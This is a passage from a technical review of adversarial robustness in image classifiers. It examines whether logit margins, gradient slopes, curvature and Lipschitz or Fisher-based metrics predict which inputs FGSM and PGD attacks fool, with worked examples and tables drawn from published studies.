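If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau)/2, so the logit margin ordered 84% of pairs correctly at a tau of 0.68 and 92.5% at 0.85. Adding the slope could correct at most the remaining 7.5% to 16%. Asante and colleagues proved that an input can have both a large margin and a high local Lipschitz constant, but in these 30 models such inputs can't often have caused pairs to be ordered wrongly.

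The slope alone could still have a high AUROC in these models, even if it adds almost nothing to the margin's predictions, because steep images may also have small margins.

The slope could improve the ranking more in the two weak models, where the logit margin ordered only 64% and 71.5% of pairs correctly. In a two-class model, whenever the logit margin misranks a pair, the two inputs must differ in sensitivity. Suppose two inputs have logit margins of 3 and 2 but input margins of 0.02 and 0.04. On the way to the boundary, the first loses on average 150 units of logit margin per unit of distance, and the second loses 50. The slope would correct the order only if it reflected these average rates, and it might not, because the rate can change along the way. With more than two classes, the nearest boundary may also belong to a class other than the runner-up.

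Ngnawé and colleagues didn't measure slopes at the inputs, so they couldn't test this explanation. But they tested the last layer's contribution by dividing each score gap by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors in that layer. Tau rose only from 0.28 to 0.32 for DI0 and from 0.43 to 0.45 for XU80. If differences in sensitivity explain the weak rankings, most of those differences must arise in earlier layers.

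They also trained a small network to predict the input margin from the model's last internal representation of an image, using 5,000 training images with margins estimated by attack. This learned score did much better than the logit margin on both weak models:

| Model and score | Kendall tau | AUROC at 8/255 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI0, logit margin | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| DI0, learned score | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |
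| XU80, logit margin | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| XU80, learned score | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |

The representation therefore contains information about the distance to the boundary that the logit margin lacks. The small network received no gradients, so the result doesn't show whether the slope would have brought the same improvement. Both values of tau are still below those of the other 30 models.

The training methods may be part of the explanation. DI0 comes from max-margin adversarial training (MMA), and XU80 comes from *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). Both methods are designed to enlarge the input margin directly. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* found that MMA leaves the logit margins of attacked training images clustered more tightly near zero than ordinary adversarial training does. If the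 margins of clean test images are also more alike, slopes would have more influence on the ranking. But an MMA model trained against Euclidean perturbations had a tau of 0.66, so the method doesn't always produce a weak ranking.

### Why a Lipschitz bound doesn't ensure the right order

A model can have a small Lipschitz constant and still not be margin-consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that the constant only limits how large the logit margin can be at a given distance from the boundary. If the margin can't change faster than 10 per unit of distance, inputs 0.02 and 0.05 from the boundary can have logit margins of at most 0.2 and 0.5. Margins of 0.15 and 0.1 satisfy both limits, but the input closer to the boundary then has the larger margin.

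They suggest that margin consistency may occur when the layers before the last one preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions that lead straight to the boundary. As evidence, they found that the input margin correlated with the distance between the internal representations of an image and its nearest adversarial example, and that this distance correlated with the logit margin. If the factor were the same for all inputs, and the last layer also treated all pairs of classes alike, the logit margin would fall at the same rate for every input. It would then rank the inputs perfectly without the slope.

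All the models in this study were adversarially trained. Ngnawé and colleagues warn that input margins may not be meaningful for models with no accuracy under attack, because all their inputs are close to the decision boundary. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) repeats this warning.

The caution is right for an epsilon at which every input is vulnerable, since there are then no robust inputs to distinguish from vulnerable ones. But the inputs can still differ in their critical epsilons. Raina and Gales found that different attacks ranked images similarly on undefended networks, which would be unlikely if the differences were only noise. The high values of tau may not hold on undefended networks, though, and the slope could matter more there.

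### False alarms from a Lipschitz-margin detector

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, published in October 2026, reports that the distribution of margins on clean images governs how often its detector mistakes those images for attacked ones. The table gives these false alarm rates for the simpler of the detector's two versions on a CIFAR-10 network, with and without adversarial training.

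| Euclidean limit on the attack | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.3% | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 29.5% | 7.0% |
| 0.3 | 74.8% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 | 92.7% | 29.8% |

The other version, which also uses a nearby point that the classifier labels more confidently, has similar rates. At a limit of 0.5, adversarial training reduced its false alarms from 93.6% to 32.2%.

The simpler version's rule shows what these false alarms are. The detector attacks each input itself, taking up to ten steps along the sign of the gradient within the limit ε. Let q be the margin before this attack and q′ the margin after it, both for the class originally predicted, so that q′ is negative if the decision has changed. The detector estimates a local Lipschitz constant L′ from the drop in the margin and flags the input if

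q + q′ ≤ c · L′ · ε

where c is a constant that depends on the norm. Because the attacked copy stays within the limit, the formula for L′ makes the right-hand side equal to q − q′. The condition then simplifies to q′ ≤ 0. The detector therefore flags an input exactly when its own attack reaches or crosses the decision boundary, and its false alarms are the clean images that this attack can fool.

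These false alarms depend on the input margin, not on the logit margin alone. Rescaling the scores would change every logit margin, but the detector would flag the same images. Adversarial training can both enlarge margins and flatten slopes, and the paper doesn't measure the two effects separately. The detector also can't show that a Lipschitz estimate predicts attacks, because its estimate uses the result of an attack.

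### Comparing inputs with similar margins

The most direct way to separate the slope from the margin is to sort inputs into bands by logit margin and calculate the slope's AUROC within each band. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, did this for a related question. They applied six mild changes to each image, such as a 2° rotation or a slight blur, and tested whether how far the scores moved helps to identify images that the classifier gets wrong.

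Researchers tested classifiers built on pretrained networks in 84 runs and divided the images in each run into ten bands by margin. Within bands, the scores of correctly and incorrectly classified images moved by similar amounts. The size of the movement had an average AUROC of 0.515 for detecting errors, and it did better than chance in only 37 of the 84 runs.

The same test could give a very different result for FGSM. In the linear approximation, the slope determines whether FGSM succeeds at a given margin and epsilon, but no such rule connects the movement of the scores to classification errors. Although that movement didn't help to detect errors, Kalita and Singh also prove that a change can flip a label only if it moves the scores far enough relative to the margin.

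Comparing inputs within bands of similar margin can fail to remove the margin's effect if the bands are too wide. The lowest tenth of the margins might run from 0.01 to 0.5, a fiftyfold range that could easily outweigh any differences in slope. The problem is worse when the slope is that of the loss, which itself depends on the margin.

Many bands are also uninformative at a fixed epsilon. If slopes run from 30 to 100 and epsilon is 0.03, the linear theory predicts that FGSM fools every input with a margin below 0.9 and none with a margin above 3. Only the bands between these values can contain both outcomes, so the average AUROC may describe only a small part of the test set. Using the critical epsilon and Kendall tau within each band avoids this problem.

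### Partial rank correlations

A partial rank correlation uses all the inputs at once. Let τ_sv be the Kendall tau between steepness and vulnerability, τ_mv the tau between small margins and vulnerability, and τ_sm the tau between steepness and small margins. The partial tau between steepness and vulnerability is

(τ_sv − τ_sm · τ_mv) / √((1 − τ_sm²)(1 − τ_mv²))

For example, suppose τ_sv is 0.4 and τ_mv is 0.8. If τ_sm is 0.5, the partial tau is zero, which suggests that the slope predicts attacks only because steep inputs have small margins. If τ_sm is 0.1, the partial tau is 0.54.

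In a similar analysis, Kalita and Singh correlated an image's margin with how often its label stayed the same under the six changes. The average Spearman correlation was 0.55, but it fell to 0.07 after they controlled for the classifier's confidence. They concluded that stability mostly reflects confidence.

A partial Kendall tau that controls for the margin can be above zero even when the slope adds no information beyond the margin. Suppose slope, margin and vulnerability are normally distributed, and slope and vulnerability each have a Pearson correlation of −0.8 with the margin but are otherwise unrelated. The partial tau between slope and vulnerability is then 0.14. One way to find the right baseline is to shuffle the slopes many times among inputs with nearly identical margins, recalculating the partial tau each time.

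The statistic can also miss a real effect, because it is a single number for the whole test set. If steep inputs are more vulnerable at small margins but less vulnerable at large ones, the two effects may cancel. The results for each band would show both effects.

### Adding the slope to a predictor that has the margin

The third method is to fit one model that predicts FGSM success from the margin alone and another that also uses the slope, then compare their AUROCs on held-out images. When Kalita and Singh used this method to predict classification errors, adding the movement of the scores and the stability of the label raised the AUROC by an average of only 0.003.

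A logistic regression of FGSM success on log margin and log slope would also test the theory. If success depends only on the margin-to-slope ratio, the two coefficients should have the same size and opposite signs. A slope coefficient near zero would mean that the slope estimate doesn't help predict success once the margin is known. A slope coefficient with the right sign but half the size of the margin coefficient could mean that the slope at the input only partly reflects how fast the margin falls along the attack.

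The slope can seem to improve prediction if the first model fits a straight line to a curved relation between the margin and attack success, because a slope that varies with the margin can make up for part of the error. Fitting a flexible curve to the margin reduces this risk. A related error arises if the model includes only the gap to the runner-up when another class has a nearer boundary, because the slope may then substitute for the missing gap.

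The gain in AUROC is also hard to interpret when the margin already predicts well. If the margin alone has an AUROC of 0.98, adding the slope can raise the AUROC by at most 0.02, and a gain of 0.01 would mean that the slope had corrected half of the misranked pairs.

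## How the size of the perturbation changes the result

Raising epsilon can change how well a slope or a margin seems to predict FGSM success, for three reasons. First, when epsilon is very small or very large, nearly all inputs have the same outcome, so there is little difference to predict. Second, between those extremes, a larger epsilon changes which inputs FGSM fools, and therefore which pairs of inputs the AUROC compares. Third, the estimate itself becomes less accurate, because the gradient at the input describes the classifier less well over a longer step. Only this third reason involves an error in the estimate.

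### When almost every input has the same outcome

If FGSM fools 10 images out of 1,000, the AUROC depends on how a score ranks those 10 relative to the other 990. The AUROC of a score with no predictive value will then typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.09, compared with 0.02 if FGSM fools 500. The AUROC is just as noisy when only 10 images resist.

Whether an epsilon is extreme depends on the network and the attack. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a CIFAR-10 network at an epsilon of 4 (out of 255), before and after fine-tuning it on adversarial examples. The table shows the network's accuracy under attack.

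| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

On the original network, PGD leaves almost no resistant images for a score to identify, so labeling every image vulnerable is correct 99.8% of the time. FGSM at the same epsilon leaves a large group of resistant images, and after fine-tuning, both attacks leave large groups.

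Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with epsilon between 2 and 128. An epsilon of 2 halved the accuracy of their Inception v3 network. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to 32 and fell to almost zero at 128. They suggest that the largest perturbations destroy the content of the image, so even people can't recognize it. A wrong label for such an image has little to do with how the classifier behaves near the original.

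### Which pairs a given epsilon compares

The AUROC compares only inputs with different outcomes, so it compares two inputs with critical epsilons of 0.010 and 0.011 only when epsilon falls between those values. It compares inputs at 0.010 and 0.050 over a range 40 times as wide, so widely separated pairs dominate the AUROC at most values of epsilon.

Suppose four inputs have critical epsilons of 0.010, 0.011, 0.050 and 0.051, and a score ranks the first two as more vulnerable than the last two but reverses the order within each pair. The score's AUROC is 1 at every epsilon from 0.011 up to 0.050, but its Kendall tau is only 0.33.

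The AUROC also tends to be higher when FGSM fools very few or nearly all inputs, even if the relation between score and vulnerability stays the same. If a score has a correlation of 0.5 with vulnerability and both are normally distributed, its AUROC is 0.73 at the epsilon where FGSM fools half the inputs and about 0.82 where it fools 2%. This rise would not show that the score works better for small perturbations. The AUROC can also change without any curvature. In the earlier example of three inputs, the slope's AUROC rose from 0.5 to 1 although every margin was linear.

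### Adding curvature to the first-order formula

Let d be the FGSM direction, with entries of +1 or −1, and let s be the slope of the margin m in the dual norm. With a second-order term, the margin after a step of size ε is

m(x + εd) ≈ m − sε + ½κε²

Here κ is the curvature of the margin along d, or dᵀHd, where H is the matrix of the margin's second derivatives. A negative κ speeds up the fall in the margin and a positive one slows it down. The decision changes where the margin first reaches zero:

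critical ε ≈ 2m / (s + √(s² − 2κm))

Quad-CLEVER uses the same formula with the Euclidean slope.

Two hypothetical inputs, A and B, each have a margin of 1 and a slope of 25, so both have a margin-to-slope ratio of 0.04. But A has a curvature of −600, and B has a curvature of 300. The table gives their margins after an FGSM step.

| Epsilon | Linear prediction for both | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|---|
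| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 0.03 | 0.25 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | −0.25 | −1.00 | 0.13 |
| 0.08 | −1.00 | −2.92 | −0.04 |
| 0.12 | −2.00 | −6.32 | 0.16 |

The critical epsilon is 0.030 for A and 0.067 for B, a difference that neither the margin, the slope nor their ratio can show.

The error of the linear prediction, as a share of the predicted fall in the margin, is |κ|ε/(2s), so it grows in proportion to epsilon. For A, it is 12% at an epsilon of 0.01, 36% at 0.03 and 96% at 0.08.

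Curvature doesn't always spoil the ranking, though. Dividing the equation for the boundary by the slope gives

m/s = ε − ½(κ/s)ε²

If κ/s, the curvature relative to the slope, is the same for all inputs, then of any two inputs for which FGSM reaches the boundary, the one with the larger ratio also has the larger critical epsilon. The ratio then ranks the inputs correctly even though the distances it gives are wrong. Ranking errors come from differences in κ/s between inputs. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) also measures curvature relative to slope, as C, and multiplies the first-order effect of a perturbation of length r by 1 + rC.

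The relevant curvature is also that of the difference between two scores. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the individual scores can curve strongly as long as their curvature relative to each other is low.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a quadratic approximation of the loss to bound the smallest perturbation in any direction, in Euclidean length. Let c be the gap between the loss and the value at which the decision changes, g the length of the loss gradient, and ν the largest curvature in any direction. The distance is then at least

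(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With g = 1 and c = 1, the first-order estimate is 1, but a curvature of 4 reduces the lower bound to 0.5. The upper bound has the same form, with g replaced by the length of the gradient's component along the direction of largest curvature. On CIFAR-10, that component averaged 43% of the gradient's length before fine-tuning and 90% after, compared with about 2% for a random direction. In the example, 43% and 90% would give upper bounds of 0.61 and 0.52.

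These bounds concern the input margin, which is the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The only curvature that affects FGSM is the curvature along its own attack direction, so strong curvature in another direction can bring an adversarial example closer without changing the critical epsilon, the smallest perturbation size at which FGSM succeeds.

A ReLU network is linear within each piece, so the second derivatives of its scores are zero wherever they exist. A useful curvature estimate therefore has to compare gradients at points a finite distance apart, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did.

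*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures nonlinearity without assuming a quadratic shape. Its measure, γ, is the largest difference between the loss and its linear approximation within epsilon of the input. When computed for the margin instead of the loss, γ plays the same role as the approximation error in the earlier condition for text attacks. Since γ cannot decrease as epsilon grows, the range in which the first-order formula is inconclusive may widen. Finlay and Oberman similarly conclude that an image with a small loss gradient and a large gap to close may still have adversarial examples nearby, because of errors in the first-order approximation.

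### How far local linearity reaches

Two studies of image classifiers seem to disagree about how far an input can be moved before its original gradient becomes misleading. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) used a linear approximation of AlexNet at each of 500 ImageNet images to calculate the largest rate at which the features after the last convolutional layer could change. The rates were between 0.2 and 1.6 in the Euclidean norm. As they moved an image in its most sensitive direction, the feature change per unit of distance fell quickly. Across a million random pairs of different images, the largest ratio of feature change to distance was only 0.0073.

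They then tested whether a step in the most sensitive direction could change the network's label. For each of 50 images, they found the shortest step in that direction that changed the label, then tried steps of the same length in 1,000 random directions. Most of the random steps did not change the label. The step in the sensitive direction changes it by design, but if that direction were no better than a random one, about half of the random steps should have changed it too.

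The local calculation gave a good direction for an attack, even though its predicted rate no longer held at the distance where the attack succeeded. However, the experiment compares directions for the same image. Ranking inputs by vulnerability would require knowing whether images with higher local constants could be attacked with shorter steps, which Zou and colleagues don't report.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) found in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* that networks are almost linear over the distances that attacks cover. They divided a step away from each test image into 100 parts and measured how far the gradient had moved from its starting value, relative to its original length. They tested a CIFAR-100 network with an epsilon of 8/255 and an ImageNet network with an epsilon of 4/255. The gradient hardly changed along random directions. It changed more along its own direction,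 by amounts that varied widely between images.

In example images, the class scores stayed close to their linear approximation all the way to an adversarial example. The approximation was less accurate for an image on which AutoAttack had failed, and Melamed and colleagues suspect that such images explain the large variation. If so, a first-order estimate is least accurate for some of the most resistant inputs.

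The MALT attack provides indirect evidence for near-linearity. It chooses which wrong classes to target using the same ratio as DeepFool, but calculates it only once, at the clean image. With these targets, a single type of attack fooled every image that AutoAttack's four attacks fooled, plus a few more on most of the networks. The ratio at the clean image therefore still identified good target classes at the distances these attacks cover. But MALT uses the ratio to rank classes for one image, which is easier than ranking images if curvature varies more between images than between classes.

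Several differences could reconcile the two studies:

- **Scale.** The steps that fooled AlexNet had a length of about 1,000 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Spread evenly over its 154,587 input values, this is a change of 2.5 per value, which is less than the 4 that Melamed and colleagues allowed on ImageNet. A larger allowed change per pixel therefore doesn't explain why AlexNet looked less linear.
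- **Norm.** Melamed and colleagues scaled the gradient so that its largest entry equalled epsilon, so most pixel values moved by less. If the largest entry were ten times the typical one, the typical change would be 0.4 instead of 4. Their steps along the gradient may thus have been shorter than AlexNet's in Euclidean length. They were also shorter than an FGSM step, which moves every value by the full epsilon.
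- **Model.** AlexNet had ordinary training, but both networks in the MALT experiment were adversarially trained. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fine-tuning on adversarial examples greatly reduced the curvature of the loss. It also cut the gap between accuracy under FGSM and under 20-step PGD from 37.8 percentage points to 4.1.
- **Output.** Zou and colleagues measured internal features, whereas Melamed and colleagues measured the network's final output. Features can change at a falling rate while a particular score difference does not.

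The difference in training probably matters most, given how much it changed the gap between FGSM and PGD at the same epsilon. But neither study varied these factors separately. Near-linearity on adversarially trained networks is therefore weak evidence that a slope will predict FGSM success on ordinary networks.

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) calculated exactly where a network passes from one linear piece to the next along a line. FGSM examples lay in different pieces from the original images, and the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. They concluded that Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation rests on a false assumption. Their result rules out exact linearity, but neighbouring pieces can have almost the same gradient, so a network can cross many of them and still be nearly linear overall.

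### Why a larger step can fail after a smaller one succeeds

In the curvature example, FGSM fools the model on input B at perturbation sizes between 0.067 and 0.1, but at 0.12 the margin is positive again and the input returns to its original class. Ignoring limits on pixel values, this can't happen in a linear model with any number of classes. Each score gap in a linear model changes at a constant rate as the perturbation grows in a fixed direction, so a gap that has fallen from positive to negative stays negative.

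In real networks, an image that FGSM has fooled can return to the correct class when the perturbation grows. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 images that it classified correctly, with epsilon from 1 to 40 (out of 255). I-FGSM's success rate soon reached 100%, but FGSM's fell at large perturbations. FGSM's rate could fall only if some images it had fooled returned to the correct class at a larger epsilon. The size of the fall is a lower limit on their share, since newly fooled images may have replaced others.

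At an epsilon of 16, FGSM fooled the model on 72.3% of the images and I-FGSM fooled it on all of them. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to FGSM's assumption that the decision boundary is linear, which fails for large perturbations.

FGSM can fool different images at different perturbation sizes even when its overall success rate stays level. Kurakin and colleagues found almost no change in accuracy between perturbation sizes of 2 and 32, but they report only totals across images, so their results don't show whether the same images were fooled at each size.

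In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) searched for the smallest one-step perturbation that fools two networks at once. They increased the size in small steps instead of repeatedly halving the search range, because the successful sizes for one image may lie in several separate intervals. Suppose FGSM succeeds on an image between 0.02 and 0.03 and again above 0.065. A halving search between 0 and 0.08 first tests 0.04, where the attack fails, and then tests only larger sizes. It ends at 0.065, more than three times the true critical epsilon of 0.02.

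### When the radius of the estimate doesn't match epsilon

If a local Lipschitz constant is computed over a radius much smaller than the perturbation size, epsilon, it can miss a steep region that the attack reaches. If the radius is much larger than epsilon, it can include steep regions that the attack never reaches. Either error can change how inputs rank by predicted vulnerability.

| Input | Rate of fall | Critical epsilon | Constant, R = 0.01 | Constant, R = 0.03 | Constant, R = 0.3 |
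|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 up to 0.02, then 100 | 0.028 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 20 throughout | 0.05 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 10 up to 0.2, then 200 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 200 |

With a radius of 0.03, the constants rank the inputs correctly (Kendall tau = 1). With 0.01, A and C tie as the least vulnerable, although A is the easiest to fool (tau = 0). With 0.3, C looks the most vulnerable, although it is the most resistant (tau = −0.33).

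A radius equal to epsilon suits a test at one fixed epsilon, but no single radius suits a test against the critical epsilon, because the critical epsilon differs between inputs. One solution is Hein and Andriushchenko's rule, which takes the largest guaranteed distance over all radii. In this example it gives 0.02 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.1 for C, which is the correct order. However, the rule requires estimates at many radii for each input, and it uses the margin as well as the Lipschitz constant.

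The radius also has to be in the right norm. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a ball with a Euclidean radius of 0.5 contains the whole FGSM step only up to an epsilon of 0.009, or 2.3/255. To contain the step at an epsilon of 8/255, the ball would need a radius of 1.74.

In the AlexNet study, Zou and colleagues define the local constant over a neighbourhood of the image but calculate it from the linear approximation at the image itself. They then take steps about 1,000 units long. The falling rate they observed results from this mismatch in scale.

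### Testing over a range of epsilon

A study that reports one AUROC at one epsilon can't separate these effects. A better test would use several epsilons for each network, such as those at which FGSM has made the network misclassify 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the images it originally classified correctly. Reporting these percentages beside the AUROCs would show where nearly all images have the same outcome, and would make networks with very different robustness easier to compare.

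An image should count as vulnerable at a given epsilon if FGSM fools the model on it at that value or any smaller one, because an attacker limited to 0.04 can also use 0.03. Under this definition, the vulnerable group never shrinks as epsilon increases, even if some images return to their original class at larger values.

The margin-to-slope ratio can be used to check linearity. In a linear two-class model, ignoring pixel limits, its AUROC is 1 at every epsilon that fools some inputs but not all. If its AUROC falls as epsilon grows, the gradient at the input no longer describes the model along the attack path. A fall in the slope's AUROC alone could also mean only that different pairs of inputs are being compared.

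If the outcome is the critical epsilon, the smallest perturbation size at which the attack succeeds, there is no need to choose a single epsilon. Kendall tau then gives every pair of inputs the same weight. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* includes a version of FGSM that raises the attack strength in steps to find the critical epsilon. The steps have to be small enough not to skip a narrow range of epsilons at which the attack succeeds.

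For ReLU networks, the method of Sotoudeh and Thakur could avoid this problem. It finds every linear piece along the FGSM line, and within each piece a score difference can cross zero at most once, at a point that is easy to calculate. This gives the exact critical epsilon and every interval in which the attack succeeds. The method often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. When they applied it to an aircraft collision-avoidance network, they found that sampling had missed a stretch of "strong left" advice within a "weak left" region.

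The search still needs an upper limit, because a very large step destroys the image. Kurakin and colleagues stopped at 16 out of 255 in their later experiments, since people see perturbations up to that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all. If the search uses the same limit, the number of images on which FGSM never fools the model should appear beside the Kendall tau.

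## Comparisons between models, and models whose gradients mislead

Much of the evidence for Lipschitz estimates compares whole networks instead of individual inputs. Researchers train several networks, average an estimate over the test images for each, and check whether the networks with lower averages resist attacks better. Finlay and colleagues did this with six CIFAR-10 models. The correlation between average estimate and robustness can be strong across networks even if the estimate ranks the inputs within every network in the wrong order. Some networks also have gradient masking, meaning their gradients are uninformative even though the networks are easy to fool. In these networks, an input can have a small slope and withstand FGSM but still be vulnerable to another attack.

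### Average gradients and image size

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using six training methods at a range of strengths, including penalties on the loss gradient and training on one-step or PGD adversarial examples. For each network, they averaged the slope of the loss in FGSM's dual norm and measured how often PGD changed the label at an epsilon of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. Vulnerability followed nearly the same curve against average slope whatever the training method, rising from roughly 10% to 30% as the slope rose from about 50 to 200.

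The choice of norm hardly mattered in this comparison, because the average Euclidean slope was almost exactly proportional to the average slope in the dual norm. But the averages can be proportional even if some images have gradients spread over many more pixels than others, so the norm may still matter for ranking images.

In a second experiment, they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained separate networks for each size. The average slope grew in proportion to image width, as their theory predicts for untrained networks, and vulnerability grew with it. Strong PGD training weakened this effect and eventually removed it.

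Image size is therefore one reason some networks have steeper gradients and are easier to fool than others. It can't explain these differences between inputs to the same network, because those inputs are all the same size.

### Local constants across training methods

In *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) compared seven training settings on several datasets. They estimated the local Lipschitz constant of the full output by searching for the largest output change within the attack's radius, and averaged the estimates over the test images. The search resembled the ten-step PGD attack they used to measure accuracy, so comparing the two measurements is partly circular. TRADES, one of the methods, penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images, and a larger β means a stronger penalty. The table shows their results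 for CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.031, with and without data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images).

| Training | Constant, no augmentation | PGD accuracy | Constant, augmentation | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 356.5 | 0.0% | 425.7 | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 33.3 | 13.7% | 28.5 | 21.3% |
| Local linearity penalty | 79.1 | 20.4% | 94.7 | 22.1% |
| PGD training | 16.9 | 33.1% | 26.2 | 43.5% |
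| TRADES, β = 1 | 30.8 | 38.1% | 28.0 | 43.7% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 27.4 | 37.0% | 22.4 | 46.6% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 19.8 | 37.3% | 13.1 | 48.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that networks with small local Lipschitz constants tend to have high accuracy under attack. With augmentation, the Kendall tau between the networks' rankings by constant and by accuracy is 0.81. Without it, tau is only 0.43, a value that random rankings of seven networks would reach about 12% of the time. On their other datasets, tau ranges from 0.52 for a small MNIST network to 1 for a larger one.

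Much of the correlation comes from the ordinary network, which has by far the largest constant and zero accuracy under attack. Among the four most robust CIFAR-10 networks trained without augmentation, the relation is mostly reversed, with a tau of −0.67. PGD training gives the lowest constant of the four but also the lowest accuracy under attack. The constant can therefore distinguish defended networks from undefended ones without correctly ranking the defended ones by robustness.

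### Ensembles under FGSM

*The robust way to stack and bag* (Tholeti and Kalyani, 2022) reports local Lipschitz constants alongside accuracy under FGSM itself. Tholeti and Kalyani combined three networks by averaging their outputs (bagging) or by feeding the outputs into another network (stacking). They used the same estimate as Yang and colleagues and chose the combinations to keep it low. The last column of this table, for CIFAR-10, divides FGSM accuracy by clean accuracy to estimate the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack.

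| Network | Local constant | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy | Correct images that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 16.9 | 58.0% | 18.4% | 32% |
| 5 layers | 18.6 | 68.6% | 18.1% | 26% |
| 6 layers | 18.5 | 72.4% | 16.9% | 23% |
| Bagged | 8.3 | 73.2% | 17.4% | 24% |
| Stacked | 7.2 | 73.2% | 19.3% | 26% |

Bagging halved the Lipschitz constant, but the bagged ensemble's accuracy under FGSM was within the range of the single networks. The three-layer network had twice the constant of either ensemble, yet of the images each model had classified correctly before the attack, it still classified the largest share correctly afterward. One possible reason is that averaging the outputs of networks that disagree can shrink the margins along with the slopes, which would leave their ratio about the same.

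The constants were more informative on MNIST. Among the single convolutional networks, the constant fell from 13.5 with two layers to 2.5 with five, and FGSM accuracy rose from 31.5% to 81.5%. But a stacked ensemble with a constant of 9.7 reached 83.5%, slightly better than the five-layer network. Over all eight convolutional networks and ensembles, tau is 0.5.

These tests used an epsilon of 0.1 for FGSM and 0.01 for PGD, so the paper's accuracies don't show which attack is stronger. An epsilon of 0.1 is also more than three times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which makes the gradient at the original image less relevant.

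### A metric based on Fisher information

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose a metric for how fast a network's predicted probabilities can change near an input. It is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which is the average of ∇log pₖ · (∇log pₖ)ᵀ over the classes k, weighted by their probabilities pₖ. With two classes, it equals

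p(1 − p) · ‖∇m‖²

where p is the probability of the true class and ‖∇m‖ is the Euclidean slope of the margin. The metric therefore contains the margin, because p(1 − p) is small for confident inputs. This can help with ranking. In the earlier example, inputs A, B and C had margins of 4, 1 and 0.5 and slopes of 100, 40 and 10. Treating those slopes as Euclidean, the metric is 177 for A, 315 for B and 23 for C, which is the correct order of vulnerability. But if all scores were ten times smaller, the values would be 24, 4 and 0.25, which wrongly puts A first although no decision or critical epsilon has changed.

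Zhang and colleagues compared four CIFAR-10 networks on 500 images, using PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. Both their metric and an average local Lipschitz constant ranked DenseNet121 as the most sensitive, followed by ResNet18, a vision transformer and VGG16. Ranking the networks by Carlini-Wagner success rate swapped the middle two, giving a tau of 0.67 with the metrics' ranking. PGD succeeded most often on the transformer, and its ranking gave a tau of 0.33. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because they had used a different attack in training.

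The ranking also depends on the type of average. ResNet18 has a higher average metric than the transformer (0.77 against 0.61), which makes it look more sensitive. But its average reciprocal is also higher (124.6 against 77.4), which makes it look more robust. The rankings differ because the steepest images dominate the ordinary average, while the flattest dominate the average of the reciprocals.

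They also tested ResNet18 on three datasets, where the local constant ranked Carlini-Wagner success in exactly the reverse order:

| Dataset | Average local constant | Carlini-Wagner success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | 0.57 | 37.1% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.29 | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.17 | 95.2% | 100.0% |

Image size may explain part of this. If the ImageNet images had the usual 224 pixels per side, changing every pixel by the same amount would move an image seven times as far in Euclidean distance as it would on CIFAR-100. Multiplying 0.17 by seven gives 1.19, which is above 0.29 and puts those two datasets in the right order. Differences in margins and the number of classes could also contribute.

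### Why model averages don't rank inputs

In this invented example, three networks each classify three inputs, and the critical epsilon is exactly the margin divided by the slope.

| Network | Slopes | Margins | Critical epsilons | Average slope | Average critical epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 20, 30 | 0.4, 1.0, 1.8 | 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Q | 40, 50, 60 | 0.8, 1.25, 1.8 | 0.02, 0.025, 0.03 | 50 | 0.025 |
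| R | 70, 80, 90 | 0.56, 0.8, 1.08 | 0.008, 0.01, 0.012 | 80 | 0.01 |

The network with the steepest average slope is the easiest to fool and the one with the flattest is the hardest, so average slope ranks the networks perfectly (tau = 1). Within each network, however, the steepest input is the hardest to fool because its margin is large enough to outweigh its slope, so slope ranks the inputs in exactly the wrong order (tau = −1).

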